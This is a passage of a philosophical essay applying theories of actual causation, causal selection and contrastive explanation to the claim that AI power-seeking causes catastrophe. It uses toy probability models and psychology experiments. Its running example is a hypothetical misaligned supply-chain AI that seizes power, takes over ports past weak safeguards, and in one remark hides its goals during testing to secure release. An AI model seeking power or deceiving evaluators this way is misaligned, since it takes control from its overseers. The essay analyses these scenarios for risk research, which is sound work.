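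One claim is true and the other false because the two routes are correlated. If D is independent of P and W, as in the original example, this happens only when the probability of D is between about 7.4% and 8.7%. Below that range both claims are true. Above it both are false, because a likely rival also causes many catastrophes by itself.

The original equation also has the same form as a counterexample to an early version of Halpern and Pearl's definition. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots a gun. In the example, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The early version counted A's loading as a cause of the death, which is clearly wrong, and later versions corrected this. For the same reason, the involvement claim shouldn't count the case in which good safeguards stop the AI and the catastrophe happens another way.

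With these numbers, the dependence claim fails only if a second route would have led to catastrophe anyway in at least 38.5% of takeovers. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives some reason to take this seriously, since it argues that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process it describes. But that process would have to go all the way to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that depending on AI isn't the same as permanent disempowerment, which requires people to lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war or a long technical stall could therefore block the second route. At present, it is hard to defend any percentage for how often that route would have led to catastrophe.

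### Delays and railroad switches

The backup might also take 30 years longer than the takeover. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives the example of heavy rain in December that delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett thinks common sense would call the rain a cause of the delay but not of the fire. In the same way, power-seeking could cause a catastrophe to come 30 years early even if some catastrophe was bound to happen. The dependence claim doesn't capture this unless it includes a date, as in "most AI catastrophes before 2050 would not have happened before 2050 had the AI not sought power". The dated version may well matter more to the people who would have lived through those 30 years.

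We can also doubt that power-seeking is even involved. Halpern discusses an engineer who flips a switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again farther on, so the train arrives either way. Few people would say that flipping the switch caused the train to arrive. But if the causal model has a separate variable for whether the train is on each track, we can hold fixed the fact that it wasn't on the left-hand one. Then the train doesn't arrive without the flip, so the flip counts as a cause. Halpern avoids this result by appealing to what is normal, since it would be strange for the train to be on neither track.

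An AI takeover could be more like the switch than like Suzy's throw. Suppose the supply-chain system seizes powers in 2030 that the same governments would have given it by 2035, with the same disastrous results. This case involves one process, and power-seeking changes the track it takes. If the backup is instead a terrorist group with a virus, the case involves two processes, and the takeover causes the catastrophe before the other can, like Suzy's rock. Philosophers don't agree on what separates the two kinds of case. Beckers reports that Andreas and Günther first attributed the difference to causal structure and later to whether the events depart from a default. Anyone who defends the involvement claim by pointing to takeovers with a backup should probably say which kind of backup they mean.

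### How necessary and how sufficient?

The but-for test gives a yes or no for one event. When we don't know all the facts, we can ask how likely a yes is. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, use three quantities that Pearl had defined earlier. For power-seeking and catastrophe they are:

- The *probability of necessity*: given that the AI sought power and a catastrophe happened, the probability that it would not have happened without the power-seeking.
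- The *probability of sufficiency*: given that the AI did not seek power and no catastrophe happened, the probability that one would have happened if the AI had sought power.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency*: the probability that a catastrophe would happen with power-seeking and would not happen without it.

To find the probability of necessity in the running example, we assume that P is true. A catastrophe then happens unless safeguards are good and no other route occurs, so its probability is 1 − 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.804. The catastrophe depends on power-seeking if safeguards are weak and no other route occurs, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784. The probability of necessity is therefore 0.784 / 0.804, or about 0.975.

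To calculate the probability of sufficiency, we assume that P and E are both false. D must then be false too, so adding power-seeking would lead to catastrophe exactly when safeguards are weak (W), which has probability 0.8. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is 0.784, the probability that W is true and D is false, because only then would a catastrophe happen with power-seeking but not without it.

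| | Original example | D raised to 0.5 | W lowered to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.784/0.804 ≈ 0.975 | 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 | 0.098/0.118 ≈ 0.83 |
| Sufficiency | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Both together | 0.784 | 0.4 | 0.098 |

Raising D makes power-seeking less necessary, because other routes would often have led to catastrophe anyway, but it doesn't make power-seeking less sufficient. Better safeguards mainly reduce sufficiency. With W at 0.1, power-seeking rarely leads to catastrophe, but when both happen, the catastrophe usually depends on the power-seeking. So evidence that AI systems would struggle to take over isn't good evidence that a catastrophe would have happened without power-seeking.

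A high probability of necessity doesn't establish the dependence claim either, because the dependence claim covers all AI catastrophes and the probability of necessity covers only those in which an AI sought power. If we lower the probability of P from 0.1 to 0.001 and change nothing else in the original example, the probability of necessity is still 0.975. But power-seeking is then so rare that only about 4% of the probability of catastrophe depends on it.

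Halpern and Pearl point out that necessity also differs from actual causation. In the example where a second route would have led to catastrophe anyway in 90% of takeovers, the probability of necessity is only about 10%, although power-seeking is an actual cause of nearly all the catastrophes in which an AI sought power. Actual causation may matter more for assigning blame, while necessity will usually matter more for deciding what to prevent.

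Tian and Pearl show that the probability of necessity can sometimes be calculated from frequencies alone. It is then 1 − 1/RR, where RR (the *relative risk*) is the probability of catastrophe with power-seeking divided by the probability without it. In the original example, the relative risk is 0.804/0.02, or about 40. With D at 0.5, it is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which is below the threshold of 2 that courts have often used for legal responsibility.

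The formula assumes that nothing influences both power-seeking and the other routes to catastrophe, and that power-seeking never prevents a catastrophe. The second assumption might be false. For example, an AI system that seized control of every biology laboratory might stop a terrorist from making a virus. If such cases are possible, the formula gives only a lower bound.

### What replaces the power-seeking?

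All these calculations set P to false, but we still have to decide what the AI system would have done instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Either answer can sound right, depending on whether we are discussing his brutality or his choice of weapons.

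In another example, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. She would have been fine if she had left the shop with nothing, but just as ill if she had paid for the cake. Whether the theft made her ill therefore seems to depend on which alternative we compare it with.

There are at least three things we could put in place of the supply-chain system's power-seeking.

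*The system has the same goals but does not seek power.* It still wants to meet its delivery targets regardless of the harm to people, but it never tries to gain more control than its task requires, perhaps because its developers gave it a strong aversion to doing so. This is the closest match to setting P to false and leaving the other equations unchanged. The system could still do great harm, for example by diverting food that people need, if that is part of the job it was given.

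*Different goals.* The system has the goals its developers intended, so it has no reason to take over. This removes the power-seeking, but also any other harm the bad goals would have done. If humanity would have been safe in this case, that shows misalignment mattered, but not how much of the danger came through power-seeking.

If nobody builds the system at all, nobody can misuse it either, and the companies that would have relied on it have to keep employing people. Much of D disappears along with P. But if a competitor builds a similar system a year later, hardly anything changes.

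Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about the dependence claim, because one imagines an obedient system with bad goals in place of the power-seeking one and the other imagines a world without advanced AI. The obedient system is the fairest test because the claim is about power-seeking. The other two replacements test whether a catastrophe depends on misalignment and whether it depends on capable AI.

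But with the first replacement, people might see that the system never sought power and trust it with more decisions, which could make some of the other routes to catastrophe more likely. An aversion to power could protect less in practice than setting P to false suggests. This matters to a developer who wants to use the dependence claim to decide what to train for, though it doesn't refute the claim about a particular takeover.

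We hold history fixed until just before the power-seeking starts and then change as little as possible, so the imagined system is as capable as the real one. As with the ranger and the matches, we shouldn't treat the absence of power-seeking as evidence of something else, such as a weaker system. Lewis ruled out this kind of backward reasoning in tests for causes.

### Power-seeking as a middle link

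In many accounts of AI risk, power-seeking is an intermediate step in a causal chain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a threat model in which training on human feedback encourages AI systems to develop misaligned goals, and the systems then adopt power-seeking strategies to achieve them. The catastrophe can depend on both misalignment and power-seeking, so identifying one as a cause doesn't rule out the other.

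An early link in a causal chain doesn't always cause the final outcome. In an example by the philosopher Douglas Ehring, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame, and the purple flame caused the ignition, but it seems wrong to say the salts caused the ignition. Similarly, training might make an AI system polite, and the system might then politely carry out a takeover that kills millions of people. The politeness training affected how the system took over, but it didn't cause the deaths. To connect misalignment to the deaths, we need to know that the bad goals explain why the system sought power at all.

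Misalignment can also do harm without power-seeking, such as when a system pursuing the wrong target slowly ruins something people depend on. The *total effect* of misalignment includes every path from it to catastrophe, while a *path-specific effect* includes only one. For a particular event, *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) isolates a path by holding the variables outside that path fixed at their actual values. We can do something similar with probabilities.

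Let M be true if the AI system is misaligned, which has a probability of 0.2. Misaligned systems seek power half the time and aligned ones never do, so P still has a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that D has a probability of 0.06 if the system is misaligned and 0.01 if it isn't, which keeps D's overall probability at 0.02. W is 0.8 as before.

| Effect of misalignment | Increase in the probability of catastrophe |
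|---|---|
| Total | 0.436 − 0.01 = 0.426 |
| Only through power-seeking | 0.406 − 0.01 = 0.396 |
| Only through other routes | 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05 |

We get the second row by letting misalignment affect P while keeping D at 0.01, as if the system were aligned. We get the third by keeping P false and letting misalignment affect D. The two path-specific effects add up to 0.446, slightly more than the total effect, because sometimes either path would have been enough. Most of the danger from misalignment in this example comes through power-seeking, but only because of the numbers I chose. If misaligned systems rarely sought power and often did harm in other ways, the total effect could be just as large with power-seeking contributing little.

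Misalignment now influences both P and D, which violates an assumption of the relative-risk formula. The probability of catastrophe is 0.812 among systems that seek power and about 0.016 among those that don't, so the formula gives a probability of necessity of about 98%. But the systems that seek power are all misaligned, while those that don't are mostly aligned. If the power-seeking systems stopped seeking power, they would still have their bad goals and a higher risk of causing a catastrophe in some other way. The correct probability of necessity is 0.752/0.812, or about 93%.

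## Why single out power-seeking as the cause?

In the running example, an AI takeover needs both power-seeking (P) and weak safeguards (W), so the but-for test treats them alike. Setting either one to false lowers the total probability of catastrophe from 0.0984 to 0.02. Yet people who worry about power-seeking AI usually call the power-seeking the cause and say the safeguards failed to stop it. The selection claim is that they are right to single out power-seeking in this way.

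David Lewis observed that we often call one of an event's many causes "the" cause, but wrote that he had nothing to say about how we choose it, or "these principles of invidious discrimination". Many philosophers followed him because they assumed that the choice reflects the speaker's concerns. The philosopher James Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, replies that people's choices follow regular patterns, which often serve a purpose.

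Woodward agrees with Lewis that some causal judgments involve no selection. When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle and Billy's arrives too late, it doesn't seem to matter how often each of them throws rocks. Woodward cites unpublished experiments with simulated collisions that support this. Participants gave the object that produced the outcome the highest possible rating and the backup zero, however common each was. Selection ranks only the factors that already count as causes, so it can't make a gradual loss of control the cause of the catastrophe if a takeover cut it short.

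### Pens, motion detectors and colliding balls

The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors should buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist can't write down an important message because no pens are left. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem, although there would have been a pen left if either of them hadn't taken one. People are less inclined to say this if professors are allowed to take pens too.

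Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, take this example from earlier work. They call the effect *abnormal inflation*. When an outcome needs several factors, people see a factor as more of a cause if it is abnormal, meaning rare or against a rule. In a companion effect, *supersession*, a factor looks like less of a cause when another factor is abnormal. If a player wins by getting heads on a coin and more than 11 on two dice, people give the coin less credit than if the dice only had to show more than 2.

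Icard and colleagues also tested what happens when any one factor is enough to produce the outcome. Participants read short stories about Billy and Suzy. In one story, both are in a room when a motion detector goes off. Suzy has permission to be there, but Billy has it only in some versions. The number of people needed to set off the detector also varies between one and two. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. A second experiment used rare events instead of broken rules. After exclusions, the two experiments had 426 and 370 participants.

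| What made the factor abnormal | Average rating when the outcome needed both factors | Average rating when either factor was enough |
|---|---|---|
| It broke a rule | Rose from 3.37 to 5.61 | Fell from 4.18 to 3.25 |
| It was rare | Rose from 4.58 to 5.58 | Fell from 4.67 to 3.89 |

The right-hand column is hard to explain if calling someone the cause is just a way of blaming them. Billy behaves equally badly in both kinds of story, but when one person is enough to set off the alarm, his breaking the rule makes people less willing to call him the cause.

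Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, used a scenario with no people in it. As Woodward describes the experiments, participants watched animations in which two moving balls, A and B, could knock a third ball through a gate. A and B each had to get past a blocker first, and one blocker stopped its ball more often than the other did. When both balls got through and the third ball needed a push from both, participants overwhelmingly named the ball that usually didn't get through as the cause. When one push was enough, they named the ball that usually got through.

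The theory of Icard and colleagues didn't predict one result. In some animations, the third ball needed pushes from both of the other balls to move, but both were blocked, so it stayed put. Either block was enough to explain this, so the theory predicts that participants would name the more common one. Instead they split evenly. Similarly, people might have no preference between explanations if asked why there was no AI takeover in a year when no AI system sought power and the safeguards were also good, though the theory predicts that they would credit whichever of these is more common.

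*Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) measured the effects more finely, with about 1,000 people in each of two experiments. A man draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar if he gets green from the left box and blue from the right. Morris and colleagues varied the shares of green and blue balls, each from 10% to 100%, which made 100 combinations, and asked how far people agreed that drawing green caused the win. Agreement rose as green became rarer and fell as blue became rarer. When either color was enough to win, people gave green more credit the more common it was.

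When the left box held only green balls, the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, dropped to 0.27, whereas the trend in the other combinations predicted between 0.41 and 0.44. None of the five models that Morris and colleagues compared captured this drop, so people seem to treat a factor that is certain to occur quite differently from one that is very likely.

### Weighing necessity against sufficiency

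Icard and colleagues explain their results with a simple procedure. To judge whether C caused E, people imagine how things might have gone, sometimes without C and sometimes with it. When they imagine C absent, they check whether it was necessary, that is, whether E would have failed to happen in the actual situation without C. When they imagine C present, they check whether it would have been sufficient for E even if the other factors had been different. The score of C combines the two:

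score(C) = Pr(not C) × necessity + Pr(C) × sufficiency

Here Pr(C) is how readily people imagine C happening. Icard and colleagues assume this depends on how common C is and whether it follows the rules, but for now we can use plain probabilities.

If we set aside the other routes to catastrophe (D) and suppose that a takeover has happened, then P and W are both true. Each was necessary for the takeover, so each has a necessity of 1. Power-seeking would be sufficient whenever safeguards are weak, which has a probability of 0.8. Weak safeguards would be sufficient whenever an AI system seeks power, which has a probability of 0.1.

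score(P) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98

score(W) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

The measure therefore singles out power-seeking by a wide margin. If A is the other factor, the score of C is 1 − Pr(C) × (1 − Pr(A)), which falls as C becomes more common. (At one point in his draft, Woodward writes that the score rises, but by his own formula it falls.) The pattern reverses when either factor is enough, because each is then sufficient and neither is necessary. The score of C is then just Pr(C), which rises as C becomes more common.

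Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency can't explain why people favor the rare factor. With D set aside, it gives the same ranking, with power-seeking at 0.8 and weak safeguards at 0.1. But the 0.8 is just the probability of W, and it would stay the same however common power-seeking became.

### Imagining nearby alternatives

*Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, by Quillien and Lucas, proposes a different account of how people imagine alternatives and what they do with them. In their model, a person imagines many versions of what happened. In each version, every factor keeps its actual value with a certain probability, called the *stability*, and otherwise takes a new value, drawn according to how common each value is. The person then works out whether the outcome happens in each version. In simple cases, where nothing influences both the factor and the outcome,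 the factor's score is its correlation with the outcome across these versions. A stability of 0.73 fitted the experiments best.

After a takeover in the running example, P keeps its actual value in 73% of the imagined versions, so it is true in those. In the other 27%, it is true one time in ten. W works the same way, with its own probability.

p = 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.757

w = 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.8 = 0.946

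The correlation between power-seeking and takeover is then √[w(1 − p)/(1 − pw)], or about 0.90. Swapping p and w in the formula gives the correlation between weak safeguards and takeover, which is about 0.38. Safeguards are weak in nearly all the imagined versions, so whether a takeover happens depends mostly on whether the AI seeks power.

Quillien and Lucas tested the model with a game in which a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are colored. Each urn holds 20 balls, of which 1, 10 and 19 are colored. Participants watched a player draw three colored balls, then rated from 1 to 9 how far each draw was the reason for the win. They rated the draw from the urn with 10 colored balls highest, at 6.52, compared with 5.52 for the urn with 1 and 5.12 for the urn with 19. The model predicts this because in many of the imagined versions of the game, the ball from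 the urn with 19 is colored and the ball from the urn with 1 is black, so the remaining draw determines whether the player wins.

Other participants saw a player draw a black ball from the urn with 19 colored ones and win with draws from the other two. They rated the rare draw 7.65 and the middle one 6.36. The urns and the rules hadn't changed, so the reversal must come from what happened in that round. This supports the idea that people imagine alternatives close to the actual case. The necessity-sufficiency measure did worse here. When all three draws succeeded, it picked the most common one, which people rated lowest.

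It isn't settled which of the two models is better. In a variant of the game that required two different colors, the necessity-sufficiency measure fitted the average ratings better, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.80 for the other model. Woodward also thinks the three-urn results can be explained without a stability parameter. On his account, people take the likeliest of the winning combinations that actually occurred and then pick its less likely member. With three colored balls, that combination is the common and middle urns, so people pick the middle one. When an outcome just needs both of two factors, as a takeover does here, the two models predict that people will single out the same one.

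A last experiment bears on cases where another catastrophe would have happened without the takeover. In a kind of pinball, the top flipper sends a ball toward one of two lower flippers, and the player wins if the ball lands in a bucket. When the unused lower flipper pointed away from its bucket, participants rated the top flipper's direction 7.11 out of 9 as the reason for the win. The rating fell to 4.95 when the unused flipper would also have sent the ball into a bucket. The railroad switch case is similar. If humanity was about to lose control anyway, people would probably be less inclined to call the AI's power-seeking the cause, even if they agreed that it was a cause.

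### When power-seeking is normal

None of these experiments was about AI, so applying them to a takeover is an extrapolation. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* reports that norms also influence causal judgments about future outcomes, so it doesn't seem to matter much that the takeover is still hypothetical.

In the running example, power-seeking scores higher as a cause under both models because it is rare. But some people who worry about power-seeking expect nearly every sufficiently advanced AI system to do it. The table shows how the scores change as power-seeking becomes more common, still with D set aside.

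| Probability of P | Probability of W | Necessity-sufficiency score of P and W | Correlation score of P and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.98 and 0.28 | 0.90 and 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.70 and 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.82 and 0.92 | 0.57 and 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 and 0.98 | 0.30 and 0.94 |

In the last row, power-seeking is common and weak safeguards are rare, and their necessity-sufficiency scores are the reverse of those in the first row. Both models always give the higher score to the less probable factor. So the more common power-seeking is among advanced AI systems, the more weak safeguards will look like the cause. Power-seeking would then be like gravity in a bridge collapse, which people don't call the cause even though the bridge wouldn't have fallen without it.

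Evidence that advanced AI would seek power by default therefore weakens one of the usual reasons for singling out power-seeking, although power-seeking may be both the default and worth singling out. If power-seeking were certain rather than just likely, the effect could be larger than the table suggests, given the sharp drop that Morris and colleagues found. Woodward also cites an older study in which people didn't count a factor as a cause at all if it was always present.

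The answer also depends on which systems we use for comparison. The *SysAdmin* benchmark found power-seeking in at most about 5% of tasks, so it is still abnormal among today's AI agents. Someone who compares a future takeover with the ordinary behavior of present systems will therefore see the power-seeking as abnormal, but may not if they compare it with what other equally advanced systems would do.

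A defender of the selection claim could reply that an event can be abnormal without being rare. Icard and colleagues describe a version of the pen story in which the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors always took them despite not being allowed to. Participants still tended to name the professor as the cause. If AI systems ought not to seize power, their doing so could still be the abnormal factor even if they all did it.

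But developers who use weak safeguards break a rule too, at least if they have a duty to contain what they build. Woodward discusses a case in which a gardener fails to water some plants and they die. People blame the gardener's failure and not the Queen's, though she didn't water them either, because watering them was his job. The AI resembles the gardener if we think of an advanced AI system as a party that can break rules, but its developer does if we think of the system as a hazard that somebody should have contained, like a tiger in a zoo.

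Two people could agree on every probability in the model and still disagree about whether power-seeking is the cause. In another study that Icard and colleagues cite, people with opposite moral views about abortion and euthanasia made opposite causal judgments about those who took part. We should expect similar disagreements about AI, and more data on how often AI systems seek power wouldn't resolve them.

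### What is the point of singling out a cause?

All this describes how people single out causes. The selection claim is that power-seeking *deserves* to be singled out, and to assess it we need to know what purpose singling out a cause serves.

One proposal is that singling out a cause identifies the best place to intervene. If dry leaves are always around and lit matches are rare, someone who wants a fire should bring a match. But as Woodward points out, someone who wants to *prevent* a fire has no reason to prefer either target, because removing the match works as well as removing the leaves. The usual defense is that the rare factor is the better target for someone who wants the outcome and no worse for someone who doesn't. This defense helps little with AI, because hardly anyone is trying to cause a takeover.

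For prevention, the important difference between factors is how easy and cheap they are to change. The standard theories leave this out, although Woodward suggests that it could well matter. Lightning is rare, but there isn't much we can do about it. Similarly, whether power-seeking is a good target depends on whether anyone knows how to train it away, not on how rare it is.

Rarity does matter for prevention when either of two causes is enough on its own. If two diseases are each fatal and one is much more common, we save more lives by preventing the common one. In the running example, this favors working on the power-seeking route (probability 0.08) over the other routes (0.02). But we can't use this comparison to decide whether to work on the power-seeking or on the safeguards.

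Selection could also be a form of diagnosis. If a patient's symptoms could come from either of two diseases and we know nothing else, we should suspect the more common one. This too would point investigators toward the power-seeking route, but it would give them no reason to pick P over W or W over P. Woodward describes how the psychologist Patricia Cheng extends this idea to outcomes that need both factors. People might ask instead what usually explains the *absence* of a fire, which is that nobody dropped a match, and so pick the match. In the running example they would likewise pick power-seeking, since its absence (0.9) is more common than good safeguards (0.2). The extension looks doubtful, though, because people showed no such preference when both balls got blocked.

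A better argument for singling out power-seeking comes from *robustness*, the degree to which a cause would still produce its effect if other things had been different. Woodward imagines a malnourished patient who dies of an infection. Without that infection, another would probably have come along and killed the patient. Woodward sees a good case for naming malnutrition as the cause, even though a coroner would record the infection, because strengthening the patient's immune system would do more than fighting infections one by one.

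Suppose that safeguards can be weak in five independent ways, each with a probability of 0.275, and that a power-seeking AI system can exploit any of them. The probability that at least one weakness exists is then about 0.8, as before. Ruling out one of the five lowers that probability only to about 0.72. The probability of a takeover therefore falls from 0.08 to about 0.072, whereas removing the power-seeking lowers it to zero. This resembles Carlsmith's comparison with nuclear contamination.

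The argument doesn't require power-seeking to be rare. *Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021) makes the general point that if we select causes to find relationships that hold in other circumstances, normality shouldn't have much influence. Suppose power-seeking has a probability of 0.9 and the AI got through the only weakness that happened to exist. The necessity-sufficiency measure, like the coroner, picks the weakness, with a score of about 0.97 against 0.35 for power-seeking, but robustness still favors power-seeking.

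However, the same argument can also support citing weak safeguards as the cause. Suppose that dozens of companies run AI systems that would seek power, and all of them rely on the same poor safeguards. If one system hadn't taken over, another would have. In this case, the weak safeguards are like malnutrition and each power-seeking system is like an infection. Robustness is therefore a reason to cite power-seeking in general as the cause rather than one particular hole in the safeguards, and to cite weak safeguards in general rather than one particular system's bid for power. It doesn't show that power-seeking in general matters more than weak safeguards in general. To show that, we would need to know whether it is harder to close all the holes or to make all the systems safe.

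### A developer, a regulator and an alignment researcher

The purpose can also vary with the listener. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, judge an explanation by how much it helps the listener do what they are trying to do. In their example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. A neighbor deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof asks why the house burned down. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are both true and, in the example, rule out equally many possibilities, but only the first helps him decide. If he were deciding whether to move to a wetter area, the drought would be the better answer.

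Harding and colleagues apply this to an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. After a fatal carriage accident, a physician attributes the death to multiple hemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a city planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. They cite different parts of one causal story, so they don't contradict each other.

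Suppose an engineer shuts down the supply-chain system just before it takes over the ports, and three people ask what caused the near miss.

- The developer has to decide what to fix before restarting the system. The useful answer may be that the system could give itself new access rights without anyone's approval.
- The regulator can't fix one company's software but can change what companies must do. For the regulator, the cause worth naming may be that no rule required an independent test before release.
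- The alignment researcher wants to know how to train the next system, and should probably hear that this one sought power because its training rewarded meeting delivery targets at any cost.

Each answer could pass the but-for test and be the right one to give. The developer and the researcher would contradict each other only if one said the other's factor had made no difference. Woodward doesn't think this kind of dependence on interests makes causal claims any less objective. Once we fix the question, it can be a matter of fact whether an answer is correct. But the selection claim is incomplete until we say what we are selecting for. "Power-seeking is the cause to focus on if you train AI systems" is much easier to defend than "power-seeking is the cause".

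Which cause a speaker should name depends more on what the listener needs than on the speaker's profession. Harding and colleagues note that if the physician had also seen the accident and had to testify about whether the driver was distracted, talking about internal injuries would be unhelpful. Likewise, an alignment researcher who advises the regulator should name something the regulator can change, even if the researcher has spent years studying power-seeking.

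Listeners can also infer more from a named cause than the speaker intends. *Learning from explanations* reports that people who know how a situation works use an explanation to infer how normal the cited cause is. If someone says that a takeover happened because the AI sought power, listeners may conclude that power-seeking was unusual for an AI system and that the safeguards were fairly normal. A speaker who thinks advanced AI systems seek power by default would mislead them by saying this.

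It might be clearer to name both factors. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) reports two experiments showing that people can treat a pair of factors as a candidate cause in its own right, and that their judgment of the pair isn't just a combination of their judgments of its members. When we set D aside, the pair of power-seeking and weak safeguards gets the maximum score of 1 on both models, because a takeover happens exactly when both are present. Someone who prefers this answer can accept that power-seeking is indispensable to every takeover and still reject the selection claim.

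## What does power-seeking explain, and as opposed to what?

Eve offers Adam an apple, and he eats it. Her offer explains why he ate the apple rather than a pear, but to explain why he ate it rather than refusing, we need to know his motives. Questions about an AI takeover also vary with the alternative. We might ask why humanity lost control for good rather than suffering a containable accident, or why a company released the system rather than keeping it in the laboratory. The contrastive claim is that power-seeking explains why there was a catastrophe rather than some alternative, so we can't assess it until someone states the alternative.

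### The parts of a why-question

The example of Adam and the apple comes from van Fraassen's *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), which treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such a question has a *topic*, the fact to be explained, and a *contrast class*, the alternatives the questioner has in mind, including the topic itself. It also has a *relevance relation*, which determines what sort of reason the questioner wants. If someone asks why blood circulates, "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are both good answers, but to different questions. People usually leave the alternatives unspoken. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) surveyed over 250 publications and concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they mention only the first.

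A why-question presupposes that its topic is true and its alternatives are false. It makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has a disease if they both have it. Similarly, if a general and an AI system seize a country and rule it together, we can't ask why the AI rather than the general ended up in charge.

Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how far it *favors* the topic, that is, shifts probability from the alternatives toward the topic. In the earlier model, misaligned systems seek power half the time and aligned ones never do. The probability of catastrophe is 0.436 among misaligned systems (odds of about 0.8 to 1) and 0.812 among those that also seek power (about 4.3 to 1). Power-seeking therefore strongly favors catastrophe over the alternative that a misaligned system causes none.

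But power-seeking also favors misalignment over alignment. Only 20% of all systems in the model are misaligned, compared with 100% of those that seek power. Power-seeking is therefore excellent evidence that a system is misaligned, but it doesn't explain why, just as a child's spots don't explain why she has measles. The relevance relation has to exclude this answer, since something a system did because it was misaligned can't explain what led to the misalignment.

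An answer can even favor the topic over its alternatives while making the topic less likely. In van Fraassen's example, ten possibilities, one of which is the topic, each have a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.09 and the other nine to 0.00001 each, so the topic is now much more likely than the others. In the same way, power-seeking could explain why a catastrophe was a takeover rather than an engineered pandemic, even if AI systems had made catastrophe less likely overall by seizing the world's biology laboratories. A good contrastive explanation is therefore not enough to support the share claim.

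### Looking for a difference

Suppose India has a famine. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not. The government's failure to build up food reserves might explain that. Lipton uses this example in *Making a Difference* to argue that explaining a contrast means finding something that differed between the two cases.

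Broadbent (2007), in *A Reverse Counterfactual Analysis of Causation*, quotes Lipton's later, more exact version, the *Difference Condition*. Put simply, we must cite a cause of the effect that has no counterpart in the contrasting case. This condition is only necessary, since there may be many such differences, some of no interest. Power-seeking can fail either of the condition's two parts.

| Question about the supply-chain system | Was power-seeking a cause? | Was it absent from the contrasting case? | Does it explain the contrast? |
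|---|---|---|---|
| Why did it cause a permanent loss of control, when a similar misaligned system that never sought power caused only a contained accident? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Why did it take over, when engineers stopped another system that also sought power? | Yes | No | No, but weak safeguards might |
| Why was it misaligned rather than aligned? | No | Yes | No, but its training might |
| Why did the company release it rather than hold it back? | Usually not | Perhaps | Usually not, but commercial pressure might |

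The contrastive claim is strongest in the first row. Both systems had bad goals, so the goals alone can't explain why only one of the accidents stayed small.

In the second row, power-seeking is a cause of the takeover but doesn't explain the contrast. David Lewis's rival account gives the wrong answer here. He thought we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause of the first that wouldn't have been a cause of the second. This system's bid for power caused its takeover and wouldn't have caused the other system's, so on Lewis's account it would explain the contrast. Lipton objects with the case of Smith, who has paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis. If Jones had syphilis too, we can't explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis by saying that Smith had syphilis. Yet Smith's syphilis wouldn't have caused Jones's paresis, so it would count as an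 explanation on Lewis's account.

The last row includes "usually" because the system might have hidden its goals during testing so that the company would release it. Its power-seeking would then have started before the release and helped cause it. Otherwise, power-seeking does little to explain why companies release dangerous systems.

Lipton also gives a practical reason for asking contrastive questions. If your car is blowing black smoke, a complete list of the causes will include many things the engine needs to run. It is more useful to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally. A complete list of the causes of a takeover would likewise include the system's skill at planning, which its operators want to keep. It would be more useful for them to ask why the system took over the ports rather than just scheduling deliveries.

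### What should the system have done instead?

Lipton's account works best when there are two actual cases to compare. There may never be two permanent losses of control, or even one, so we often have to imagine the other case and decide what the system does in it. This is the earlier problem of what replaces the power-seeking. Some philosophers build the answer into the causal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes causal claims that specify an alternative to the effect, to the cause, or to both.

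Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, defends including a contrast for both the cause and the effect, so that a causal claim has four parts: one event *rather than another* causes one outcome *rather than another*. Roughly, the claim is true if the second outcome would have happened had the second event happened. His example is a railroad switch with three settings. "Local" sends the train to the station slowly, "express" sends it there quickly, and "broken" sends it to disaster. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive. The setting caused them to arrive if the alternative was broken, but not if the alternative was express, since they would then have arrived anyway. Setting the switch to local rather than express did, however, cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly.

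We can apply this to the supply-chain system by keeping the contrast in effects fixed, as a permanent loss of control rather than a contained accident, and varying what the system would do if it didn't seek power.

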